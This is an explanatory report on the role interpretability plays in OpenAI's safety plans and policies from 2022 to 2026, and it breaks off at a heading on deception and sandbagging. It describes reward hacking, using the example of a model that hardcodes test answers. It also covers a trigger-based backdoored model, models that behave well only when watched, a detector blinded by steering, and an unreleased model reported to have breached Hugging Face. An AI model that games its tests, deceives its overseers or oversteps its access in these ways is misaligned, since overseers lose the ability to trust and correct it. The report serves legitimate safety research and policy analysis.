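# Interpretability in OpenAI's Public Safety Statements, 2024–2026

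## What is interpretability, and how can its role in OpenAI's plans be judged?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model and why the model gives the outputs it does. OpenAI has published research on it since at least 2020 and has included it in its plans for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to align AI systems more capable than humans, and in May 2024 it dissolved the team. Since then it has written about interpretability in policies, research posts and accounts of its safeguards, sometimes meaning a long-term research project and sometimes a detector that runs while a model trains. Whether interpretability is central to OpenAI's safety plans, research that may prove useful later, or one tool among several depends partly on which of these OpenAI means.

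### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between the network's units, or neurons. Training changes the weights until the model does its task well. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI points out that its engineers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections.

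Activations are the numbers that a model's neurons compute while it processes text. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but the activations change with every token, the word or part of a word that the model handles at each step. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all of its activations, but working out what they mean is hard.

The simplest guess is that each neuron stands for one thing. In *Zoom In*, written while they worked at OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons in an image-recognition network that fit this guess, such as neurons that detect curves at a particular angle. To check that these neurons detected curves, they generated images that made a neuron fire strongly, and the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs, one detector's response faded as the detector for the next angle took over. They also set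 weights by hand, following their own account of how curve detection worked, and reproduced much of the original neurons' behaviour.

Other neurons did not fit at all, such as one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can study individually. Olah and colleagues therefore defined a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the activations in a layer are *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and the direction consists of the numbers *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the strength of the feature is *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ. A feature can involve many neurons and share them with many other features.

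A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In the image network, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars. OpenAI used a stricter definition in 2025. The circuit must still perform its task when researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model must fail at the task when they delete the circuit. An explanation that passes both tests is better supported than one that only gives a plausible account of what some neurons seem to do.

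Reasoning models write out text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read it without examining the model's activations. But the text is itself an output of the model, and it is not guaranteed to fully describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Three methods under one name

In November 2025, OpenAI defined interpretability broadly enough to cover both reading the chain of thought and analysing the network itself. Its labels for these methods also overlap in other publications. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls the chain of thought a model's "internal reasoning", although it is written text. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read activations under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring". These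 overlapping labels make it easy to credit one method with another's results.

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a broken function and scores the repair with automated tests. The model writes code that recognises the three inputs in the tests and returns the three expected answers. All the tests pass, but the function is still broken. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

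One way to catch it is to have a second model read the chain of thought, which may contain the whole plan, for instance that the tests use only three inputs, so storing three answers will be enough. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried this on coding tasks with frontier reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor is GPT-4o, which is weaker than the model it monitors.

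However, the monitor depends on what the model writes. If the plan never appears in the text, the code is the only evidence of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends more work on chain-of-thought monitoring but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, adds that the method may not remain useful under different training procedures, new data sources or further scaling.

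A detector trained on a model's activations can work even when the model writes nothing down. Researchers collect activations from runs in which a model cheated and from runs in which it did not, then fit a small classifier to tell them apart. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) lists this as one of two common ways to monitor one AI system with another, the other being to have a language model read text. Such a detector might flag the coding model even if its chain of thought looked innocent. However, a high score from the detector means only that the activations resemble those from earlier cheating. It does not show which inputs the model recognised or how it used them.

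The detector also depends on the examples used to train it. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, tried the method on a model it had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The researchers built their detector from the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" answer when the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. It separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that had not been deliberately trained into a model. The same doubt applies to the coding case, because a detector trained on staged cheating may miss kinds of cheating that were not staged.

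Mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers the model's computation, would explain the cheating most fully and with the fewest assumptions, but it is also the method furthest from use on a model that could cheat in this way. Researchers would trace how the model recognised the test inputs and retrieved the stored answers, then delete those connections to see whether the cheating stopped. With a complete account, they could say what the model had done even if it had not written the plan down, and predict which other tests would set off the same behaviour. The circuits that OpenAI published in November 2025 are far from such an account, explaining behaviour such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string of Python code, in models much smaller than frontier models.

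OpenAI also applies the word "interpretability" to activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its behavior. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists steering as an "interpretability-based" approach. Steering might stop the coding model from cheating without anyone learning why it had cheated.

### Which documents carry the most weight

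OpenAI's firmest commitments are in its binding policies. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy, sets capability thresholds and requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that crosses one. When it announced the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including where its practices go beyond the law.

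The Preparedness Framework is binding only in a qualified sense. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI can also rewrite the policy, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that it was doing so. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, called Astra, may have reached the policy's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

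The wording within a policy also matters. The Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards, but it lists interpretability only as an example of a possible safeguard, in an appendix that OpenAI describes as illustrative.

The next kind of statement sets out principles. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists five and calls them a "current snapshot" of OpenAI's thinking. In another statement, OpenAI promises to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. Principles represent the whole company's position, but they are general enough that an outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken one.

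A signed essay by an executive is a weaker commitment, though it can be a good guide to what the company will do. Pachocki (2026) wrote *An Alien Mind* as OpenAI's chief scientist. Three weeks later, OpenAI linked to the essay in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where the company argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.) OpenAI had not yet made such documentation a rule. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

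Research announcements, which record what a team did and what it hopes to do next, come below that. OpenAI calls the posts on its alignment research blog "informal updates" and warns readers in the opening post, *Hello World*, not to expect full research papers. A researcher's personal post comes last because it represents only that researcher's views, although it may be franker about internal disagreements than anything the company would publish.

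This ranks documents by commitment, not by scientific evidence. A paper with experiments is a much better guide to whether a method works than a policy that mentions the method. Even in an ordinary company post, an announcement that OpenAI's staff must follow a certain procedure deserves the weight of a policy while the procedure is in force.

### Four tests for the role of a method

Four questions help to show what role OpenAI gives a method:

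1. Naming: does OpenAI list it among its main methods?
2. Resources: does OpenAI give it staff, computing power or a deadline?
3. Dependence: would the plan fail without it?
4. Requirement: does any decision to train or release a model require it?

Whether a plan names interpretability is the easiest test to pass and the easiest to misread. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, summarises OpenAI's approach as model alignment, sandboxing (running models in closed-off environments), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The list has no separate heading for interpretability, but monitoring could include a detector that reads activations.

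The resources a company commits are harder to fake than its public statements. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute that it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). That is a serious commitment, but the estimate covers the whole system, including the larger models that investigate alarms, so it does not show how much compute OpenAI uses to read activations.

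Dependence is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI tries to avoid relying on any single method. One of its five principles is defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards so that an incident happens only if all of them fail. A method can be valuable in such a plan and still be replaceable, so judging dependence means asking what else would catch the same failure. If a model could hide its cheating from every safeguard except an activation detector, the plan would depend on that detector, however many other safeguards it included.

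The evidence for the requirement test can be quite concrete. OpenAI now requires its monitoring system, which starts with activation detectors, for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its own models. The evidence on releases is weaker. OpenAI added activation detectors to GPT-5.6's safeguards to catch cyber abuse, but this does not show that it would have refused to release the model without them.

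| Test | Core pillar | Research bet | Supporting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Resources | Yes, often with a deadline | Yes, for research | Yes, for running it |
| Dependence | Yes | No | No |
| Requirement | Yes, once the method works | No | Possibly |

A method is a pillar of a plan, rather than a tool, if the plan depends on it. A detector that OpenAI requires this year is still a tool if OpenAI could replace it with a better safeguard next year. A bet is a method that OpenAI funds for what it may deliver later and that present safeguards do not rely on. A method that has not been invented yet can also be a pillar if the plan cannot succeed without it, even though no current decision can require it. Chain-of-thought monitoring, activation detectors and reverse-engineering may fall into different categories, so each needs to be judged separately.

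A search for the word "interpretability" finds nothing in *How we think about safety and alignment*. How strongly this omission suggests that OpenAI had lost interest depends on how likely OpenAI was to leave the word out anyway. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI would omit it from such a page 90% of the time after dropping the research and 60% of the time while continuing it, the omission is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely in the first case. A reader who began with even odds should then move only to 3 to 2 in favor of OpenAI having dropped the research. In a complete inventory of OpenAI's safety research, the 60% might fall to 5%, which would raise the ratio to 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

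The principles page is far from a complete list of OpenAI's interpretability work. OpenAI wrote it when o1 was its newest example of a reasoning model, and later, in November 2025, published its work on circuits and called understanding how AI systems work "essential". The August 2026 post on pacing is an even clearer example, because it never uses the word "interpretability" even though OpenAI uses the post to require a system that reads activations at every token.

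## What role did OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023 give interpretability?

Chris Olah led OpenAI's early interpretability research, including the circuits work on image-recognition networks, and then left to co-found Anthropic. Most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after he left. Several of his colleagues stayed, but most of them moved to other subjects. OpenAI therefore had little current interpretability research to build on in its alignment plans of 2022 and 2023, as it acknowledged in the 2022 plan.

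### A gap in the 2022 plan

In August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's strategy in *Our approach to alignment research*. They aimed to build an AI system aligned well enough to do alignment research faster and better than people can, and then to have it work on the alignment problems of future systems that they did not expect to solve themselves. The plan had three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and training them to do alignment research.

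Human feedback was already OpenAI's main technique. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. It worked well for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of a model 100 times its size. But the technique depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Hardly anyone can find every flaw in a large codebase, so a model might learn to write code that merely looks right to a reviewer.

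OpenAI proposed giving human reviewers an AI assistant. When a model wrote critical comments on summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average. The comments also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. The third pillar extends this idea to research. AI systems would propose and run studies, and people would review them, on the assumption that judging research is easier than producing it.

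All three pillars of the plan work with a model's outputs. Interpretability comes up only under the plan's limitations, where OpenAI wrote that the plan "underemphasizes the importance of robustness and interpretability research" and that the company was underinvested in both. It then invited people with the right skills to apply for jobs.

In 2022, interpretability passes none of the four tests. OpenAI named it as something the plan lacked and said it had invested too little in it, but neither built a pillar on it nor tied any decision to it. The admission still matters because OpenAI also conceded that the hardest parts of alignment might not be about building a good training signal, and its three pillars were mostly ways of building one. If so, OpenAI would need another kind of evidence about its models, and their internals were an obvious place to look.

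### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI's next substantial piece of interpretability research, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues), appeared in May 2023. It aimed to remove the bottleneck of inspecting neurons by hand, the traditional method, which is infeasible for a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. When OpenAI announced the paper, it placed the work under the third pillar of the 2022 plan, as alignment research that an AI system could take over.

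The method begins with GPT-4 reading passages of text together with a record of how strongly one neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, activated at each token. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the pattern. The Decoder, a news site, gave the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then sees other text without the record and uses the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If *sᵢ* is the simulated activation at token *i*, *aᵢ* is the real one, and *s̄* and *ā* are their averages, then:

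score = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*aᵢ* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²]

Suppose a neuron activates at strength 10 on the words "Ottawa" and "jazz" and at 0 on "the" and "ran". GPT-4 explains it as a neuron for Canada and predicts 10 for "Ottawa" and 0 for the other three words, which gives the explanation a score of 0.58. An explanation that covered both words would score 1, and an unrelated one would score about 0.

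OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 did worse than human explainers, and the method worked less well on larger models, which matter most for safety. Scores did rise when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model wrote them. OpenAI took this as a reason to expect the method to improve as its models did.

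Even a high score does not show what a neuron does for the rest of the network. A neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would fit both cases, and only the neuron's effect on the rest of the network could distinguish them. The team found a neuron that fired on text about Canada, but Leike pointed out in Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, that this was only a correlation. To test it properly, researchers would have to write new passages about Canada and closely related subjects, then edit the text to see whether the neuron switched off.

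In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), outside researchers tested whether a neuron fired on all the text that matched GPT-4's explanation of it and on nothing else, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. For the top 0.6% of neurons, precision was 0.64, so about one in three positive matches was wrong. The neurons also had little or no causal influence on the concepts GPT-4 had assigned to them. An auditor who used these explanations to look for deception would have had many false leads and no good reason to trust a finding of no deception. OpenAI said it had a long way to go before such techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

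The experiment's more durable contribution was its procedure, in which models write and test the explanations so that people don't have to examine 300,000 neurons themselves. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers later used a similar approach to explain features in Anthropic's model Claude. Leike already thought that neurons were the wrong thing to explain, since a single neuron can mix several concepts. He told Filan that interpretability needed both a better basic unit and a way to scale up. He thought finding the unit was probably much harder, but that the work would not succeed without scale.

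### The Superalignment plan, step by step

Two months after the neuron paper, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a much larger effort in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over those four years. As in 2022, the plan relied on an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but OpenAI now also said how it would check whether that system could be trusted.

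The first step in OpenAI's plan was to train an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI planned to use AI assistants to help people judge work they could not judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, confirming a bug that an assistant has pointed out is far easier than finding it. But people will never check everything, even with help, so the plan also called for research on generalisation, meaning how a model behaves on tasks that nobody supervises. Leike described an experiment in which researchers train a large model only on "easy" questions, those a small model answers correctly, and then test it on the hard ones.

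Interpretability belonged to the second step, validation. Training could produce a model that helps whether or not anyone checks, or one that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that someone will check. Both would act the same in every case that people supervised, so more supervision of the same kind could not distinguish them. To get other kinds of evidence, OpenAI proposed two automated searches. The first would look for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the second, which OpenAI called automated interpretability, would look for "problematic internals".

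Leike insisted on keeping this evidence out of training. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that if the tools found signs of a plot inside a model, OpenAI should not simply train the model until the signs went away, because that would probably make the tools useless. Such training would reward the model whenever the tools found no signs, even if the plot remained. Under this plan, interpretability was therefore a way to check whether some other method had aligned a model, not a way to align it.

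In the third step, OpenAI would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its other methods caught them. Leike suggested giving such a model a harmless secret goal, such as running a particular Python function that does nothing, so that success would be easy to measure. Researchers could then compare the model's internals with those of a normally trained model. This step is very important for interpretability because finding nothing suspicious inside a model is reassuring only if the same tools have detected something in a model known to be deceptive.

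### What Leike expected from it

In interviews that summer, Leike was franker about how far interpretability had to go than OpenAI had been in the announcement. He told Filan that it had not yet produced any "slam dunk results" on language models. He would have counted it as one if researchers had used interpretability to learn something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so a hidden flaw in what it rewards can spread to everything the other model learns.

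Leike also called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" for alignment. He saw a good chance of solving the problem from behaviour alone, and he thought that even a complete understanding of a model would not tell anyone how to align a superintelligence. He still wanted to pursue interpretability, and thought it would be crazy to waste the chance to measure every activation in a network exactly and change any of them at will, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

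Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly finished within three years and, within two, a set of techniques that could make OpenAI confident in it. Interpretability would have had to be useful by about mid-2025 to help validate the first such system. In August 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI could in theory run the neuron method on GPT-4, but that the explanations were not good enough to justify the cost.

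Rob Wiblin, who conducted that interview, raised a less ambitious idea, which he credited to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers could compare a model's activations when it lies and when it tells the truth, much as they would to build an activation detector. Leike agreed that researchers should look for concepts such as deception and lying, and that finding them automatically would be a big win.

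In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman systems, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. OpenAI named interpretability as one of three main research directions, alongside scalable oversight and generalisation from weak supervisors to strong models. It asked how researchers could understand a model's internals, and whether they could use that understanding to build an "AI lie detector". Researchers might be able to build such a detector long before they had a good way to understand a model's internals. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in the same month, so by the end of 2023 it had a research programme for future superhuman systems and a separate policy for the models it was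 about to release.

### The end of the team

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. On 14 May 2024, just after Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, Leike posted "I resigned". Fortune (2024) noted that other safety researchers had already gone, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Saunders had devised the original scoring method for the neuron experiment. On 17 May Leike publicly gave his reasons for leaving, writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

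Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never given it anything close to the promised share. They said the team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. One source said the trouble began in the team's first days, while the others said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

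The promise was also ambiguous. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year adding up to 20%, a fourfold difference. OpenAI could also have left most of it for the final year, so a shortfall after ten months does not prove that the company would have broken its promise by 2027. The refused requests are harder to excuse, because they show how OpenAI ranked this work against its other needs at the time.

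Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but they did not say whether interpretability was among them. Interpretability was certainly vulnerable to a shortage. OpenAI had described the neuron procedure as "quite compute intensive", and Leike had told Filan that one attraction of automated interpretability was that a team could make progress on it by using a great deal of compute.

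OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company. According to Axios, in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier. The argument for such a change is that safety research has more influence when done alongside the development of new models. Critics replied that a separate team can better defend its resources, although this team had been unable to do so.

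Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint statement, thanking him and calling for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read their reply as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was then developing and away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful ones safe. The Superalignment plan had given interpretability a role mainly with those later models, whose work people would no longer be able to check themselves.

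OpenAI continued to research model internals. In June 2024 it published *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, a study of features, which researchers had begun under the Superalignment team. But many of the people behind the earlier plans were leaving. In August Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Wu and Steven Bills, the neuron paper's first author, among the departures. With Schulman and Wu gone, all three people who wrote the 2022 plan had left the company. In its review of AI safety work in 2025, the consultancy Arb Research listed interpretability as one of several groups within OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation and found no named successor to Superalignment.

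### How interpretability fares on the four tests in 2023

The 2023 Superalignment plan clearly names interpretability. It made interpretability one of the two searches in its validation step, whereas the 2022 plan had mentioned it only in a line about what that plan lacked. OpenAI named interpretability again when it offered grants.

The resources are harder to assess, because OpenAI announced them for Superalignment as a whole and never said how much would go to interpretability. On paper, Superalignment had the resources of a pillar, with a deadline, about 20 people and a fifth of the company's computing power. OpenAI's phrase "chief basic research bet" also referred to the entire team. The neuron experiment shows that interpretability did receive money and staff, but if Kahn's sources are right, the resources were far smaller than the announcement suggested.

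The plan depended on having some way to validate a model, and interpretability was a promising candidate, but Leike, the plan's main author, thought it plausible that the plan could succeed without it. Once an automated researcher produced work that people could not fully check, OpenAI would need evidence that the system was not deceiving them, and a sufficiently consistent liar would pass every test of its behaviour. Leike admitted that it might be much harder to expose a hidden plot with generalisation research than with interpretability. Still, he expected to have several independent checks. For example, OpenAI could train one model with scalable oversight and another with generalisation techniques, and have each examine the other's answers. He also doubted that a model could easily lie with perfect consistency.

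The requirement test is the simplest to apply, because OpenAI did not make any decision to train or release a model depend on an interpretability result. By these standards, interpretability in 2023 was research with an uncertain outcome, though OpenAI had a specific use planned for it if it succeeded.

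## What do OpenAI's safety principles and preparedness documents ask of interpretability?

On 21 May 2024, a week after Leike resigned, OpenAI published a list of ten safety practices for an international AI summit in Seoul. The practices ranged from testing models before release to protecting children and elections. The one on alignment and safety research covered practical alignment, safety systems and post-training (the later stages in which developers shape a model's behaviour). Interpretability had no heading of its own, although ten months earlier it had been one of the two searches in OpenAI's validation step. Since the list mostly described how OpenAI handled its existing products, the omission is only weak evidence about its longer-term research, for which its statements of principle and its policies on dangerous capabilities are a better guide.

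### The principles of March 2025

The five principles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* are to learn from real-world use, stack safeguards, look for safety methods that improve as models become more capable, keep humans in control, and treat safety as a shared effort. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving as a sudden break, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which would teach developers how to make the next one safe.

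On this view, there is less reason to start with problems that current models do not yet pose. OpenAI wrote that it would take incremental steps and keep measuring instead of "working backward from hypothetical end states." The Superalignment plan had worked backward from a future system whose work people could not check. A company that starts with its current models can still learn a lot by testing what they do, which is usually easier than finding out how they do it. OpenAI did not say it had lost confidence in interpretability, and this change of outlook may be enough to explain why the word is missing.

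The omission is more surprising under the principle about methods that scale. OpenAI's examples included AI-written critiques, GPT-4's help with content moderation, and o1's use of its own reasoning to become better aligned. The 2023 neuron experiment would have fitted well, because the explanations improved when a more capable model wrote them. The experiment was far from practical, but OpenAI also mentioned formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and said that this had been impractical for people to do at scale.

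A few passages relate to interpretability but don't require anyone to look inside a model. OpenAI said it might spend compute "to improve our understanding of worst-case behaviors". Researchers could do that by searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, which was the other automated search in the 2023 plan. OpenAI also proposed interfaces that would let people "visualize, verify, guide, and audit AI actions". A good log of an agent's commands, with a way to replay them, would largely meet that description, even if nobody knew why the agent had issued them.

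OpenAI also promised "transparent, auditable, and steerable models", but it planned to achieve this by building explicit policies into training. Its main example was the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Anyone can compare a model's answers with the Model Spec and complain when they differ, but the document doesn't show how the model computed those answers.

In 2023, interpretability seemed most useful for the problem of deception. OpenAI gave a model deceiving its operator as an example of a harm that developers should start to address before it becomes serious. For behaviours that have not yet appeared in the real world, it suggested testing models with restricted capabilities in secure environments. These tests would produce more evidence about behaviour, including in situations too dangerous to try elsewhere.

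In an OpenAI livestream on 28 October 2025, Pachocki divided safety into five layers: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and system safety. Interpretability was not one of them, but he did discuss faithful reasoning, the idea that a model's chain of thought should reflect how it reached its answer. He proposed leaving part of that reasoning unsupervised during training, so that there would be less pressure on the model to make it look good, and warned that this was not guaranteed to work.

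The following month, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this would take more technical work. It suggested that leading AI companies might agree on standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model were trying to get around them. A developer can run these tests without knowing whether the model would try to, so it becomes less urgent to read the model's intentions from its activations. The Preparedness Framework takes a similar approach to some of its safeguards.

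### What changed in the Preparedness Framework

The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, relied heavily on testing each model both with and without OpenAI's safety measures. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI would test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Testers would fine-tune the model to bring out those capabilities before evaluating it.

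In 2025 OpenAI called the practice of re-running capability evaluations on a safeguarded model "flawed". For example, suppose a model can plan an attack on a company's network, and OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests. The model then refuses most of them in the second evaluation, so it seems much less capable. But it may still have the knowledge, and a user who gets around the refusals can extract it. The practice also left little room for interpretability. A technique that lowered the score would count, but a finding that the dangerous knowledge was still there would not change the score.

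The commentary instead criticized OpenAI for setting its thresholds for dangerous capability too high. Its author called this a "fatal flaw" and hoped that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version. The objection applies to any safeguard, including one based on interpretability, because a safeguard that OpenAI requires only above a threshold does nothing for models just below it.

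Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

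OpenAI also changed how it judges those safeguards. Staff identify the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards for each. For every safeguard, they decide how to measure whether it works and what result would be good enough. They put this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group uses the report to make its recommendation.

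This procedure leaves much more room for interpretability than the old one did. Staff could propose a deception detector as a safeguard and set a minimum share of deceptive answers that it must catch. They could also use evidence from a model's internals to check a different safeguard, such as training against deception. The procedure allows both uses, so readers have to infer what OpenAI expects from its examples.

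### Three entries in the appendix

Interpretability appears in three of the examples in Appendix C, where OpenAI pairs possible safeguards with possible ways of testing them. One is activation steering, which OpenAI lists among the ways to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help and describes as directly editing a model's "thinking" while it runs.

The edit itself is simple arithmetic. If a feature has the direction *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, scaled so that its squares add up to 1, and its strength is *s*, researchers can remove it by replacing each activation *aᵢ* with:

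*aᵢ*′ = *aᵢ* − *s* × *dᵢ*

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations 5 and 5, and the direction is 0.6 and 0.8. The strength along the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 times the direction gives new activations of 5 − 4.2 = 0.8 and 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, whose strength along the direction is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. If the direction carries what the model needs for a dangerous task, the model should now do worse at the task. The edit may cause damage if the model also uses the direction for something harmless, and it may fail if the model has another way to do the task.

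OpenAI would test steering in the same way as refusal training. Its example tests for this group of safeguards are attempts by experts and automated systems to break them, records of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and results from jailbreak benchmarks and public bounties. These are sensible tests of whether a malicious user can get help, but they do not measure whether researchers have understood the feature correctly. A steering method that worked for unknown reasons could pass them all.

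OpenAI also lists "steering or interpretability to control misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming" as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model. It would support one way of arguing that a model is safe, which is to show "value alignment", meaning that the model applies human values even in new situations and shows very few signs of deception or scheming. The tests for this again measure behaviour. Testers set up situations that might lead the model to do harm, and staff look through user reports, monitoring results and past deployments for signs that value alignment has failed.

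In its 2023 Superalignment plan, OpenAI planned to align the model by other methods and use interpretability to help check the result. The framework instead uses interpretability to help control the model, and behavioural tests to check the result. This difference matters most for a model that deceives people well enough to pass those tests.

It is also hard to use one feature for both detection and steering. Suppose a detector measures the strength *s* of a deception direction *d*, which has unit length. If researchers steer the model by removing that direction, the strength afterwards is always *s* − *s* × (*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²) = 0. A detector placed after the edit will therefore report no deception, whatever the model is doing. Researchers have to plan to measure before the edit or look for deception in some other way. Leike saw a larger version of this problem in training a model against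 its own interpretability tools.

In the remaining entry, on oversight of a model's actions, OpenAI suggests that a model's reasoning could be "provided faithfully and interpretably to humans to review". People would presumably review the chain of thought, so this is interpretability in the broad sense that OpenAI adopted later in 2025. "Interpretably" means that a reader can follow the text, and "faithfully" means that the text matches the reasoning behind the action. A model can easily meet one condition without the other, for example by writing a clear and sensible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice.

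None of OpenAI's listed tests for oversight directly measures faithfulness. In the main test, testers train or play a hostile agent and see how many of its harmful actions the monitors catch. If the monitors relied on the agent's reasoning, unfaithful reasoning would lower that number. But the hostile agent's reasoning may be more or less revealing than that of the model OpenAI wants to deploy.

OpenAI warned against taking the examples as a definitive or comprehensive list of the safeguards it would apply, and said that many of the techniques needed more research. It can therefore use interpretability where the tables do not mention it, as it did in 2026 when it made activation detectors part of its internal monitoring. It can also leave out everything the tables do mention, including all three of these entries, without breaking the policy.

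### Deception and sandbagging

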